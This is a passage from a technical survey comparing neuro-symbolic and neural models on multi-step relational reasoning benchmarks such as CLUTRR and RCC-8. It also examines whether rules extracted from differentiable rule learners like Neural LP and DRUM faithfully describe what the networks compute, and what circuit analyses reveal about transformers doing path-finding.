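The order in which relations are combined can also matter. Consider the chain father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother. Combining from left to right produces the intermediate relation "father's father's brother's daughter", which may never have occurred in training. Combining the last five relations first gives "aunt", and a father's aunt is a great-aunt. The EpiGNN therefore works forwards from the first person and backwards from the last, and joins the two results at the people in between. Two rule-based systems, R5 and NCRL, can combine any neighbouring relations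 next. R5 selects them with a tree search and learns explicit rules, while NCRL uses a recurrent network and keeps its rules implicit.

### Accuracy by chain length

The next table gives accuracy in percent for chains of 5, 8 and 10 links. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step. NBFNet is a graph network that, like the EpiGNN, represents each person relative to the first, but without the probability distributions.

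| Model | Trained on 2–4 links: 5 | 8 | 10 | Trained on 2–3 links: 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| CTP, simplest version | 99 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 94 | 89 |
| EpiGNN, product | 99 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 90 | 85 |
| Edge Transformer | 99 | 96 | 92 | 84 | 63 | 55 |
| LSTM | 98 | 84 | 78 | 95 | 81 | 75 |
| Graph attention network | 99 | 71 | 68 | 76 | 54 | 45 |
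| NBFNet | 83 | 53 | 53 | 44 | 34 | 31 |
| Greedy neural theorem prover | 68 | 59 | 52 | 45 | 32 | 31 |

With training chains of up to four links, the top four models are hard to separate. The test set has 823 problems spread over six lengths, so one percentage point at each length is little more than one problem. Removing the four-link chains from training makes the differences much larger. At ten links, R5 loses one point, the EpiGNN 13 and the Edge Transformer 37. Khalid and Schockaert suggest that the limited number of distinct three-link chains favours rule learners, which need less data. The EpiGNN's result also varied between runs, with two standard deviations equal to 13 points.

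Two rows complicate the case for built-in logic. The greedy theorem prover has plenty of logical structure but comes last. It is a faster relative of the original prover that considers only the facts and rules that best match each goal. Minervini and colleagues found that it never fitted the training problems as well as the CTP did, even after careful tuning, so its low scores come from failed training. The LSTM has no logical structure beyond repeating the same step, yet it beats both graph networks on long chains and loses only three points when trained without the four-link chains.

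The table does not include a standard transformer. The closest baseline uses the transformer's multi-head attention, and Minervini and colleagues trained it on the same facts, written as a sequence of person, relation and person. They plot its accuracy but do not list the figures. After training on chains of two and three links, the baselines generally coped with four or five links, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer chains. At nine links, the attention network was significantly worse than the simplest CTP (p ≤ 0.0001). On CLUTRR, Bergen and colleagues compared the Edge Transformer with relation-aware transformers, which add information about pairs to ordinary attention, but not with a standard transformer.

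The logical systems' advantage also depends on the benchmark. GraphLog tests new combinations of learned rules on graphs of about the same size as in training, so it measures compositional generalisation more than depth. On its five hardest rule sets, R5 averages 75%, the EpiGNN 72%, the Edge Transformer 60% and the CTP 54%, based on the scores listed by Khalid and Schockaert. An ordinary graph attention network adapted to labelled edges averages 61%, which is higher than the CTP, although the CTP easily beats this kind of model on CLUTRR.

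### Which part of the EpiGNN helps?

Khalid and Schockaert removed parts of their network one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy over all the lengths they tested. RCC-8 is a spatial task described below.

| Version | CLUTRR | RCC-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 99 | 96 |
| Forward direction only | 94 | 84 |
| Vectors need not be probabilities | 36 | 38 |
| Different way of combining relations | 29 | 13 |

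The large drops in the last two rows may have little to do with generalisation. RCC-8 has eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. The altered network averaged 13% even with the short training lengths included, so it learned essentially nothing. A better test would compare how versions that all solve the training problems perform on longer ones. The version in the bottom row also changes more than one thing, because it uses a conventional multiplicative formula preceded by a four-layer network.

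### When several paths must agree

A CLUTRR problem normally has a single path between the two people. Sinha and colleagues also tried adding a second path of true but unnecessary facts. When the graph attention network was trained without these extra facts, adding them to the test problems cut its accuracy from 100% to 24%, but it reached 98% when it was trained with them. Either path alone was enough to answer those problems, but Khalid and Schockaert built harder ones that can't be answered from any single path.

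RCC-8 uses eight relations to describe how two regions of space relate, such as touching, partly overlapping, or one lying inside the other. Suppose region *a* touches *b* from outside, and *b* lies inside *c* without touching its boundary. These two facts imply that *a* either partly overlaps *c* or lies inside it. Suppose also that *a* contains *d*, with their boundaries touching, and that *d* partly overlaps *c*. This second pair of facts implies that *a* either partly overlaps *c* or contains it. Each pair allows three of the eight relations, because RCC-8 distinguishes whether an inner region touches the outer one's boundary. Only partial overlap is compatible with both pairs, so *a* must partly overlap *c*.

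The result now depends on how the network combines the messages from the two paths. If each path gives its three possible relations a probability of ⅓, taking the minimum leaves only partial overlap above zero, and rescaling raises it to 1. Adding the messages and rescaling gives partial overlap only ⅓ and each of the four wrong relations ⅙. The EpiGNN did best on these problems with the minimum and best on CLUTRR with the product. Khalid and Schockaert found that the network could not learn this choice in training, so the designer has to make it.

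They conclude that systems such as R5, NCRL and the CTP cannot handle these problems, because the conclusion of a rule would have to be "one of these three relations". But this is a limit of those systems and not of Horn clauses. A predicate can stand for a set of possibilities:

```
overlaps_or_inside(X,Z)   ← touches(X,Y), strictly_inside(Y,Z)
overlaps_or_contains(X,Z) ← contains_at_edge(X,Y), overlaps(Y,Z)
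overlaps(X,Y)             ← overlaps_or_inside(X,Y), overlaps_or_contains(X,Y)
```

Forward chaining with these three rules solves the example. Eight relations form only 255 non-empty sets, so the program stays finite. The last rule requires two conclusions about the same pair. A system that collapses one path at a time cannot apply it, so its logical bias is too narrow here.

The second benchmark uses the interval algebra, which has 13 relations between periods of time, such as "before" and "during". In both benchmarks, models train on graphs with one to three short paths, of up to three or four relations (the paper gives both figures), and the test paths have up to nine. On the hardest RCC-8 setting, three paths of nine relations, the EpiGNN scored 80%. The Edge Transformer was close behind on most RCC-8 problems but fell further behind on the hardest. R5 and the CTP did badly, but Khalid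 and Schockaert scored them zero from five relations upwards because they were too slow, taking more than 30 minutes to answer.

A larger version of the test separates the two best models further.

| Test | EpiGNN | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| RCC-8, 6 paths of 9 relations | 85 | 70 |
| Interval algebra, 6 paths of 9 relations | not stated | 19 |
| RCC-8, 8 paths of 15 relations | 74 | did not fit in memory |
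| Interval algebra, 8 paths of 15 relations | 77 | did not fit in memory |

The Edge Transformer has a memory problem because it stores a vector for every pair of objects and compares these vectors through every third object. The EpiGNN stores one vector per object in each direction. It still needs enough rounds, and its accuracy on paths of k relations jumped once it ran for k rounds. Khalid and Schockaert retrained the EpiGNN for each number of rounds, so this does not show that it can run for more rounds than it was trained with, as some looped transformers can.

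### Large language models and hidden rules

General-purpose language models have a different starting point because their training data already includes a great deal of text about families. *PBEBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing programs from examples, also reports results for a range of openly available models on CLUTRR. The models received the stories with a fixed prompt and no training on the task. Models trained to reason at length generally did better than the others, though the gap was smaller than on PBEBench's own problems. The scores combine all chain lengths, so they do not show how accuracy changes as chains get longer.

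A model that already knows that a son's son is a grandson doesn't have to learn that rule, and learning the rules was half of the original task. SLR-Bench, by Helff and colleagues, restores that half by giving language models inductive logic programming problems as prompts. A program invents a hidden logical rule, writes a prompt asking the model to infer it, and generates a second program to check the answer. In its tests, *PBEBench* found that reasoning models were again generally ahead, but by less than on CLUTRR.

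OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss, scored highest on both benchmarks at medium reasoning effort. They did worse at high effort, mainly because they more often failed to finish reasoning and gave no answer. As with R5's zeros, the effect of a limit on running time or length can be mistaken for a failure of logic. These results cover open models from 2025 and are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Khalid and Schockaert did not include language models in their tests with several paths.

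### What a fair comparison requires

To attribute a difference in accuracy to built-in logic, an experiment has to rule out the other explanations:

- The models train and are tested on the same problems, with the same set of possible answers.
- They all receive parsed facts, or all read raw text.
- They have similar numbers of parameters and use similar amounts of computation.
- The researchers tune the baselines as carefully as their own model.
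- They report every random seed, including failed runs. The Neural Logic Machine's perfect scores, for example, came only from successful ones.

No comparison here meets all five.

| Comparison | Same problems | Same input | Similar size and computation | Tuned baselines | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network and BERT (Sinha and colleagues) | yes | no | no | yes | 10 |
| CTP and attention network (Minervini and colleagues) | yes | yes | not shown | yes | 10 |
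| EpiGNN and Edge Transformer (Khalid and Schockaert) | yes | yes | no | yes | 10 on CLUTRR, 3 elsewhere |
| EpiGNN and published R5 or CTP scores (Khalid and Schockaert) | partly | yes | no | by others | varies |

The last row affects how to read the accuracy table. Khalid and Schockaert ran the EpiGNN, the Edge Transformer and NBFNet themselves, and copied the other scores from earlier papers after failing to reproduce the CTP's results. For training on two and three links, their own runs used 35,394 training problems, the copied results used 10,094, and the test sets differed. R5 therefore scored higher with fewer training examples, but on a different test set. The possible answers may also differ, because Minervini and colleagues describe nine relation types that ignore gender, such as "child", while Khalid and Schockaert list 22. If both descriptions are right, the copied CTP scores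 come from an easier task.

Minervini and colleagues come closest to comparing logic with a transformer on equal terms. They tuned each baseline twice, once for accuracy on three-link problems and once for nine-link problems, so the attention network's failure was not merely due to settings chosen for short chains. But the main system they compared it with used a rule pattern, two relations joined by a shared person, that exactly matches the one that generates CLUTRR's answers. Neither they nor Khalid and Schockaert tested a looped transformer, which would show how much of the gap repetition alone can close.

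## Whether the learned rules explain what the network computes

R5, which lost the least accuracy on long CLUTRR chains, answers questions by applying explicit rules. Most differentiable rule learners instead compute answers from numerical weights, and a separate procedure turns the weights into rules after training. These rules may be readable and look right to an expert without accurately describing what the network computes. They describe it accurately only if they derive exactly the conclusions the trained network gives for any set of input facts, in which case the rule extraction is called faithful.

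### Rules as products of matrices

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural LP, a rule learner for knowledge graphs. It stores each relation as a matrix of zeros and ones. As in the matrix version of the path program, a rule body becomes a product of matrices, which counts the paths from x to y that follow the body's relations in order. Each rule also has a confidence, so the score of a possible conclusion is

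score(x,y) = Σ (confidence of the rule) × (number of matching paths from x to y)

where the sum runs over all possible rules. With 12 relations, there are 1,728 bodies of three atoms. Neural LP avoids giving each one its own confidence by weighting the relations separately at each position:

(Σₖ a₁ₖMₖ) · (Σₖ a₂ₖMₖ) · (Σₖ a₃ₖMₖ)

Here Mₖ is the matrix of relation k, and aₜₖ is its weight at position t. A recurrent network generates these 36 weights for each relation that Neural LP has to predict. Further weights allow rules with shorter bodies.

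To print the rules, a program calculates each rule's confidence by multiplying the weights of the relations in its body. If "brother" has weight 0.6 in the first position and "parent" has weight 0.5 in the second, the rule with the body brother(X,Z), parent(Z,Y) has confidence 0.3. Yang and colleagues want a distribution over many rules, so they don't round the weights to select a single rule when making predictions.

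### How wrong rules gain confidence

Weighting each position separately has a side effect. Suppose Neural LP should learn two rules for uncles:

```
uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)
uncle(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y)
```

It must then give weight to "brother" and "husband" in the first position and to "parent" and "aunt" in the second. If all four weights are 0.5, the four rules formed by pairing a first relation with a second get the same confidence.

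| Body | Confidence | What X is to Y |
|---|---|---|
| brother(X,Z), parent(Z,Y) | 0.25 | uncle |
| husband(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y) | 0.25 | uncle |
| brother(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y) | 0.25 | uncle or father |
| husband(X,Z), parent(Z,Y) | 0.25 | father or stepfather |

Other weights can't solve the problem. If the weights are a₁ and a₂ in the first position and b₁ and b₂ in the second, the two right rules have confidences a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and the two wrong ones have a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. Multiplying the two confidences in either pair gives a₁a₂b₁b₂, so at least one wrong rule has a confidence at least as high as the weaker right rule's.

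*DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) proves that, when a rule's confidence is a product of weights, a series of other rules connects any two learned rules. Each rule in the series differs from the next by one atom, and none has lower confidence than the weaker of the original two. The proof works for bodies of any length. It replaces each original rule's atoms, one at a time, with the relation that has the highest weight in that position. No replacement lowers the confidence, and both rules end up as the same top rule, so the two sequences of replacements can be joined. If the original rules have three atoms each and share none, there are at least two rules between them, and those rules need not be true. In Neural LP, the result applies to rules of the maximum length.

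Their system, DRUM, adds up several copies of the product, each with its own weights. Two copies are enough for the uncle example, because each can put all its weight on a different correct rule. In general, one copy per rule is enough, although the proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

Sadeghian and colleagues then asked two computer science students to go down each system's ranked list of rules and mark the first wrong one, without telling them which system had produced which list. The students found five correct rules before the first error in DRUM's list for "father" and two in Neural LP's. For "sister" the counts were ten and three, and for "uncle" both were six. This is decent evidence that DRUM's rules look better, though it covers only three relations. The students judged only the lists, so the test doesn't show whether the rules account for the network's predictions.

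### When two paths count for more than one

The scores of both systems depend on how many paths match a rule, and a Datalog rule can't count. We can see the consequence by adapting a medical example from Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*. Suppose a network has learned this rule with a confidence of 0.3, and accepts a conclusion if its score is above 0.5:

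```
diagnose(X,D) ← contact(X,Z), has(Z,D)
```

| Alice's contacts with flu | Network's score | Network's diagnosis | Diagnosis by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.3 | none | flu |
| Bob and Carol | 0.6 | flu | flu |

If we print the rule, it gives a diagnosis that the network doesn't. If we leave it out because 0.3 is below the threshold, nothing explains the diagnosis in the lower row.

No other Datalog program can match the network either. If a program that doesn't name Carol did match it, that program would have to derive Alice's flu from the facts about Bob and Carol. Replacing "Carol" with "Bob" throughout the derivation would leave every step valid, because no rule names Carol and Datalog allows two variables to stand for the same person. The derivation would then use only the facts about Bob, so the program would also diagnose flu in the upper row, where the network doesn't.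 A program that does name Carol fails in the same way with some other person it doesn't name.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, use this argument, with different numbers, to prove that some Neural LP networks have no faithful Datalog program. They call a set of rules sound if the network gives every conclusion the rules derive, complete if the rules derive every conclusion the network gives, and faithful if it is both. Printing only the rules whose confidence is above the network's own threshold is enough to make the set sound, but completeness is harder to achieve.

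They also measured how incomplete the sound rules are on 12 datasets drawn from three knowledge graphs. On the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 datasets, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the network predicted. On the WN18RR datasets, they typically derived 5% to 30%. With a threshold of 0.5, the share was 0.0% on all 12. One reason is that the confidence of a three-atom rule is a product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. So hardly any single rule passes the threshold, while the network adds up many small contributions.

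DRUM also counts paths. Wang and colleagues found that the rules extracted from it derived less than 7% of its predictions on datasets from the same three knowledge graphs. The rules therefore explained very little of what the network did on these datasets, though the students may well have been right that DRUM's rules were better.

### Networks that allow faithful rules

Tena Cucala and colleagues fix Neural LP by replacing every sum with a maximum. Alice's score is then 0.3 whether she has one infected contact or twenty. A conclusion passes the threshold only if a single rule with enough confidence matches the facts. The extraction procedure prints exactly the rules that have enough confidence, so the printed rules are faithful.

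A maximum sends a gradient only to the largest input, which harmed ∂ILP but did little harm here. The new version, Max-Neural-LP, was more accurate than the original on nine of the 12 datasets and took about as long to train. Its largest losses were on two WN18RR datasets, where accuracy fell from 48% to 27% and from 46% to 17%. The original had also done badly on these two. It found fewer than 1% of the missing facts, and rejecting every test fact would have scored 50% because half of them were false.

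Another option is to keep the network and use a richer rule language. Wang and colleagues add inequalities, which make a rule with confidence 0.3 faithful:

```
diagnose(X,D) ← contact(X,Z), has(Z,D), contact(X,W), has(W,D), Z ≠ W
```

A rule with confidence c and a threshold β needs ⌊β/c⌋ + 1 different matches, where the brackets mean rounding down. If c were 0.1, Alice would need six infected contacts, and the rule would have 12 body atoms and 15 inequalities.

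Different bodies can also combine to pass the threshold, so the program needs a rule for each sufficient combination. With 12 relations, which can also run in reverse, there are 600 bodies of one or two atoms, and 576 of them have two. If each two-atom body can contribute zero, one or two matches, there are 3⁵⁷⁶ combinations to check, a number with 275 digits. Wang and colleagues prove that their procedure gives faithful rules for any DRUM network, but they don't consider it practical and acknowledge that rules with so many atoms may be hard to interpret.

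They therefore offer a procedure that needs less computation and works on a fixed set of facts. For every conclusion the network draws from those facts, the procedure traces the matching paths and writes one rule that requires them. The rules are sound for any set of facts, but complete only for the original set. The slowest run took about 170 seconds because a few entities in that dataset had so many links that the procedure had up to 1.5 million paths to trace.

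SMDRUM and MMDRUM are simplified versions of DRUM. SMDRUM takes the maximum within each copy of the product but still adds up the copies, so a faithful rule can require several chains at once. MMDRUM uses the maximum everywhere, and each faithful rule is a single chain. It can't learn the rule that someone who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen of it, because that rule needs two chains between the same person and country. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four versions of each dataset except Family.

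| Network | Faithful rules | FB15K-237 | NELL-995 | WN18RR | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | chains with inequalities | 58 | 72 | 75 | 90 |
| SMDRUM | up to three chains together | 54 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| MMDRUM | single chains | 54 | 65 | 58 | 93 |

Faithful extraction from MMDRUM took less than ten seconds on each of the 12 datasets other than Family, but MMDRUM was 17 points less accurate than DRUM on WN18RR. SMDRUM lost less accuracy, but its complete extraction hadn't finished after three hours on the smallest FB15K-237 dataset when rules could have three atoms. The papers report extraction times but not how many rules were extracted, so they don't show how much a person would have to read.

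A rule can faithfully describe what a network computes and still be false. One of MMDRUM's top rules for Family is brother(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), brother(Z,Y). If Al and Ben are brothers, this rule implies that Al is his own brother. Because the rule is faithful, the network makes the same mistake, whereas a mistake in an unfaithful rule might not be in the network. Faithfulness also concerns only the step from input facts to conclusions, so a faithful rule can't show whether the network derived the wrong facts from an image.

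Later work extends the question to graph networks. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) gives a negative answer in its title, and *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) considers networks that average the messages they receive.

### Rounding the weights

Other rule learners get readable rules by rounding their weights. With ∂ILP, one can keep only the definitions whose weights pass a cut-off. If training puts all the weight on one definition, the rounded program and the network agree, provided both run for the same number of rounds. If definitions below the cut-off keep some weight, the two can disagree. ∂ILP doesn't count paths within a round, but it double counts across rounds, so even a definition with a small leftover weight can eventually push an atom past 0.5, although the rounded program would contain no rule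 for it. Differentiable Logic Machines reduce this gap by adding noise during training, which drives the weights towards 0 or 1.

GLIDR, the learner for branching rules, has a softmax in each slot, and training may leave the weight spread over several predicates. Johnson and colleagues point out that such a slot behaves roughly like an OR. Their extraction procedure therefore keeps the most heavily weighted predicates in a slot, up to a chosen share of the total weight, and joins them with "or". They tried several procedures, and none worked best for every rule. One result was this rule for nieces:

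```
niece(X,Y) ← niece(X,Z), (aunt(Y,X) or uncle(Y,X)), brother(Y,Z)
```

Under the rule, X is Y's niece if Y is X's aunt or uncle and is also the brother of some Z whose niece is X. An aunt can't be a brother, so the rule never applies when Y is an aunt. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the network added the last two atoms because "aunt or uncle" doesn't show whether X is a niece or a nephew. As an exact rule, niece(X,Z) would have been enough. But because the weight is split between "aunt" and "uncle", neither can reach a full score alone, so the added atoms partly compensated for the split.

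Neural DNF models change the network until it matches its rules. "DNF" stands for disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. In the version of Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, truth values run from −1 to 1, and each unit computes

y = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(maxᵢ|wᵢ| − Σᵢ|wᵢ|)

A unit adds its weighted inputs (1 for true, −1 for false) to a bias β and passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1. The unit acts as AND when the parameter δ is 1 and as OR when δ is −1. If an AND unit has two weights of 6, β is −6. The total is then 6 if both inputs are true and −6 if only one is, so the output is almost exactly 1 or −1. If the weights are 6 and 1, β is −1, and the total is still 4 when only the first input is true. The unit outputs "true" in that case, so printing it as an AND of both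 inputs would be wrong.

After training, Baugh and colleagues remove weights that barely affect performance, retrain the rest, and set each remaining weight to 6, −6 or 0, using the cut-off that works best on validation data. The rules can then be read directly from the connections. They describe the final network almost perfectly, but they describe the original network only to the extent that rounding preserved its behaviour. Equal accuracy before and after rounding wouldn't prove that the behaviour was preserved, because the two networks could make different mistakes.

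Ordinary training also causes a problem when outputs are read as truth values. Suppose a network that chooses among three bird species has final totals of −2, 1.5 and 3. The usual loss function compares the totals and gives the third species a probability of 0.81. But tanh turns both 1.5 and 3 into values above 0.9, so the rules would assign the bird to two species. Baugh and colleagues add a temporary layer during training that accepts a species only if no other is true. The resulting models classified about as well as ordinary neural networks. However, their rules are propositional, and the bird rules start from attributes that people had labelled.

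Logical Neural Networks, which Riegel and colleagues at IBM proposed in 2020, need no extraction because every neuron has a logical formula from the start. An AND neuron computes β − Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If β and all the weights are 1, this is the Łukasiewicz t-norm. An input with a weight of 0.2 could be completely false and still leave the output at 0.8, so training has to keep the weights within limits that preserve the behaviour of AND. People can then read the formulas without rounding. But someone has to supply the formulas or a template for them, and two networks with the same formulas can give different answers about uncertain facts if their weights differ.

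### Circuits inside ordinary transformers

An ordinary transformer has no slots that correspond to predicates, so researchers have to find out by experiment what its parts do. For *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small six-layer model to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the edges, a goal and the root, and the model outputs the path from root to goal. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

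Writing the first step is the hard part, because the model has to know which branch leads to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it works upwards from the goal:

1. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so one vector holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the position where the model will write its answer.
2. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies its start. This moves the model one level up the tree.

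They call this backward chaining because it starts from the goal. The circuit also matches forward chaining with a single rule, leads_to_goal(X) ← edge(X,Y), leads_to_goal(Y), where the only starting fact is that the goal leads to itself. The layers have separate weights, so the model had to learn this step five times, which limits it to five levels.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the model. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, then replacing its output with its output for any other tree that has the same node in that place should make no difference. They made such replacements and measured how much of its performance the model kept, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means no loss. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1.

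To handle longer paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes at once and stores these partial paths at token positions it no longer needs. The last layers join them to the path from the goal. Disrupting the stored paths had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it substantially hurt performance beyond that. As a fallback, the model makes an educated guess by favouring children that have children of their own, since a node without any can't lead further.

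These experiments test the steps a network takes by swapping its internal vectors, whereas faithful rules only have to match the network's conclusions, which it could reach in another way. The experimental evidence is weaker in another respect, because it measures average performance on sampled trees and guarantees nothing about any particular tree. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although they trained the model on shuffled lists.

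More recent studies have found related mechanisms. One of the looped transformers that Liang and colleagues examined follows one relation per loop. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives weights with which a one-layer transformer can trace a path in a tree in either direction. That model writes out one step at a time, so it doesn't need a separate layer for each level of the tree.

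The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study that found a three-stage mechanism for abstract reasoning in large language models. In the middle layers, certain attention heads continue a pattern over abstract variables instead of particular words, which is a little like applying a lifted rule. The survey presents this as evidence that transformers can develop symbolic structure without built-in logic. The finding still falls well short of a set of rules that would predict a language model's answer to a new problem.
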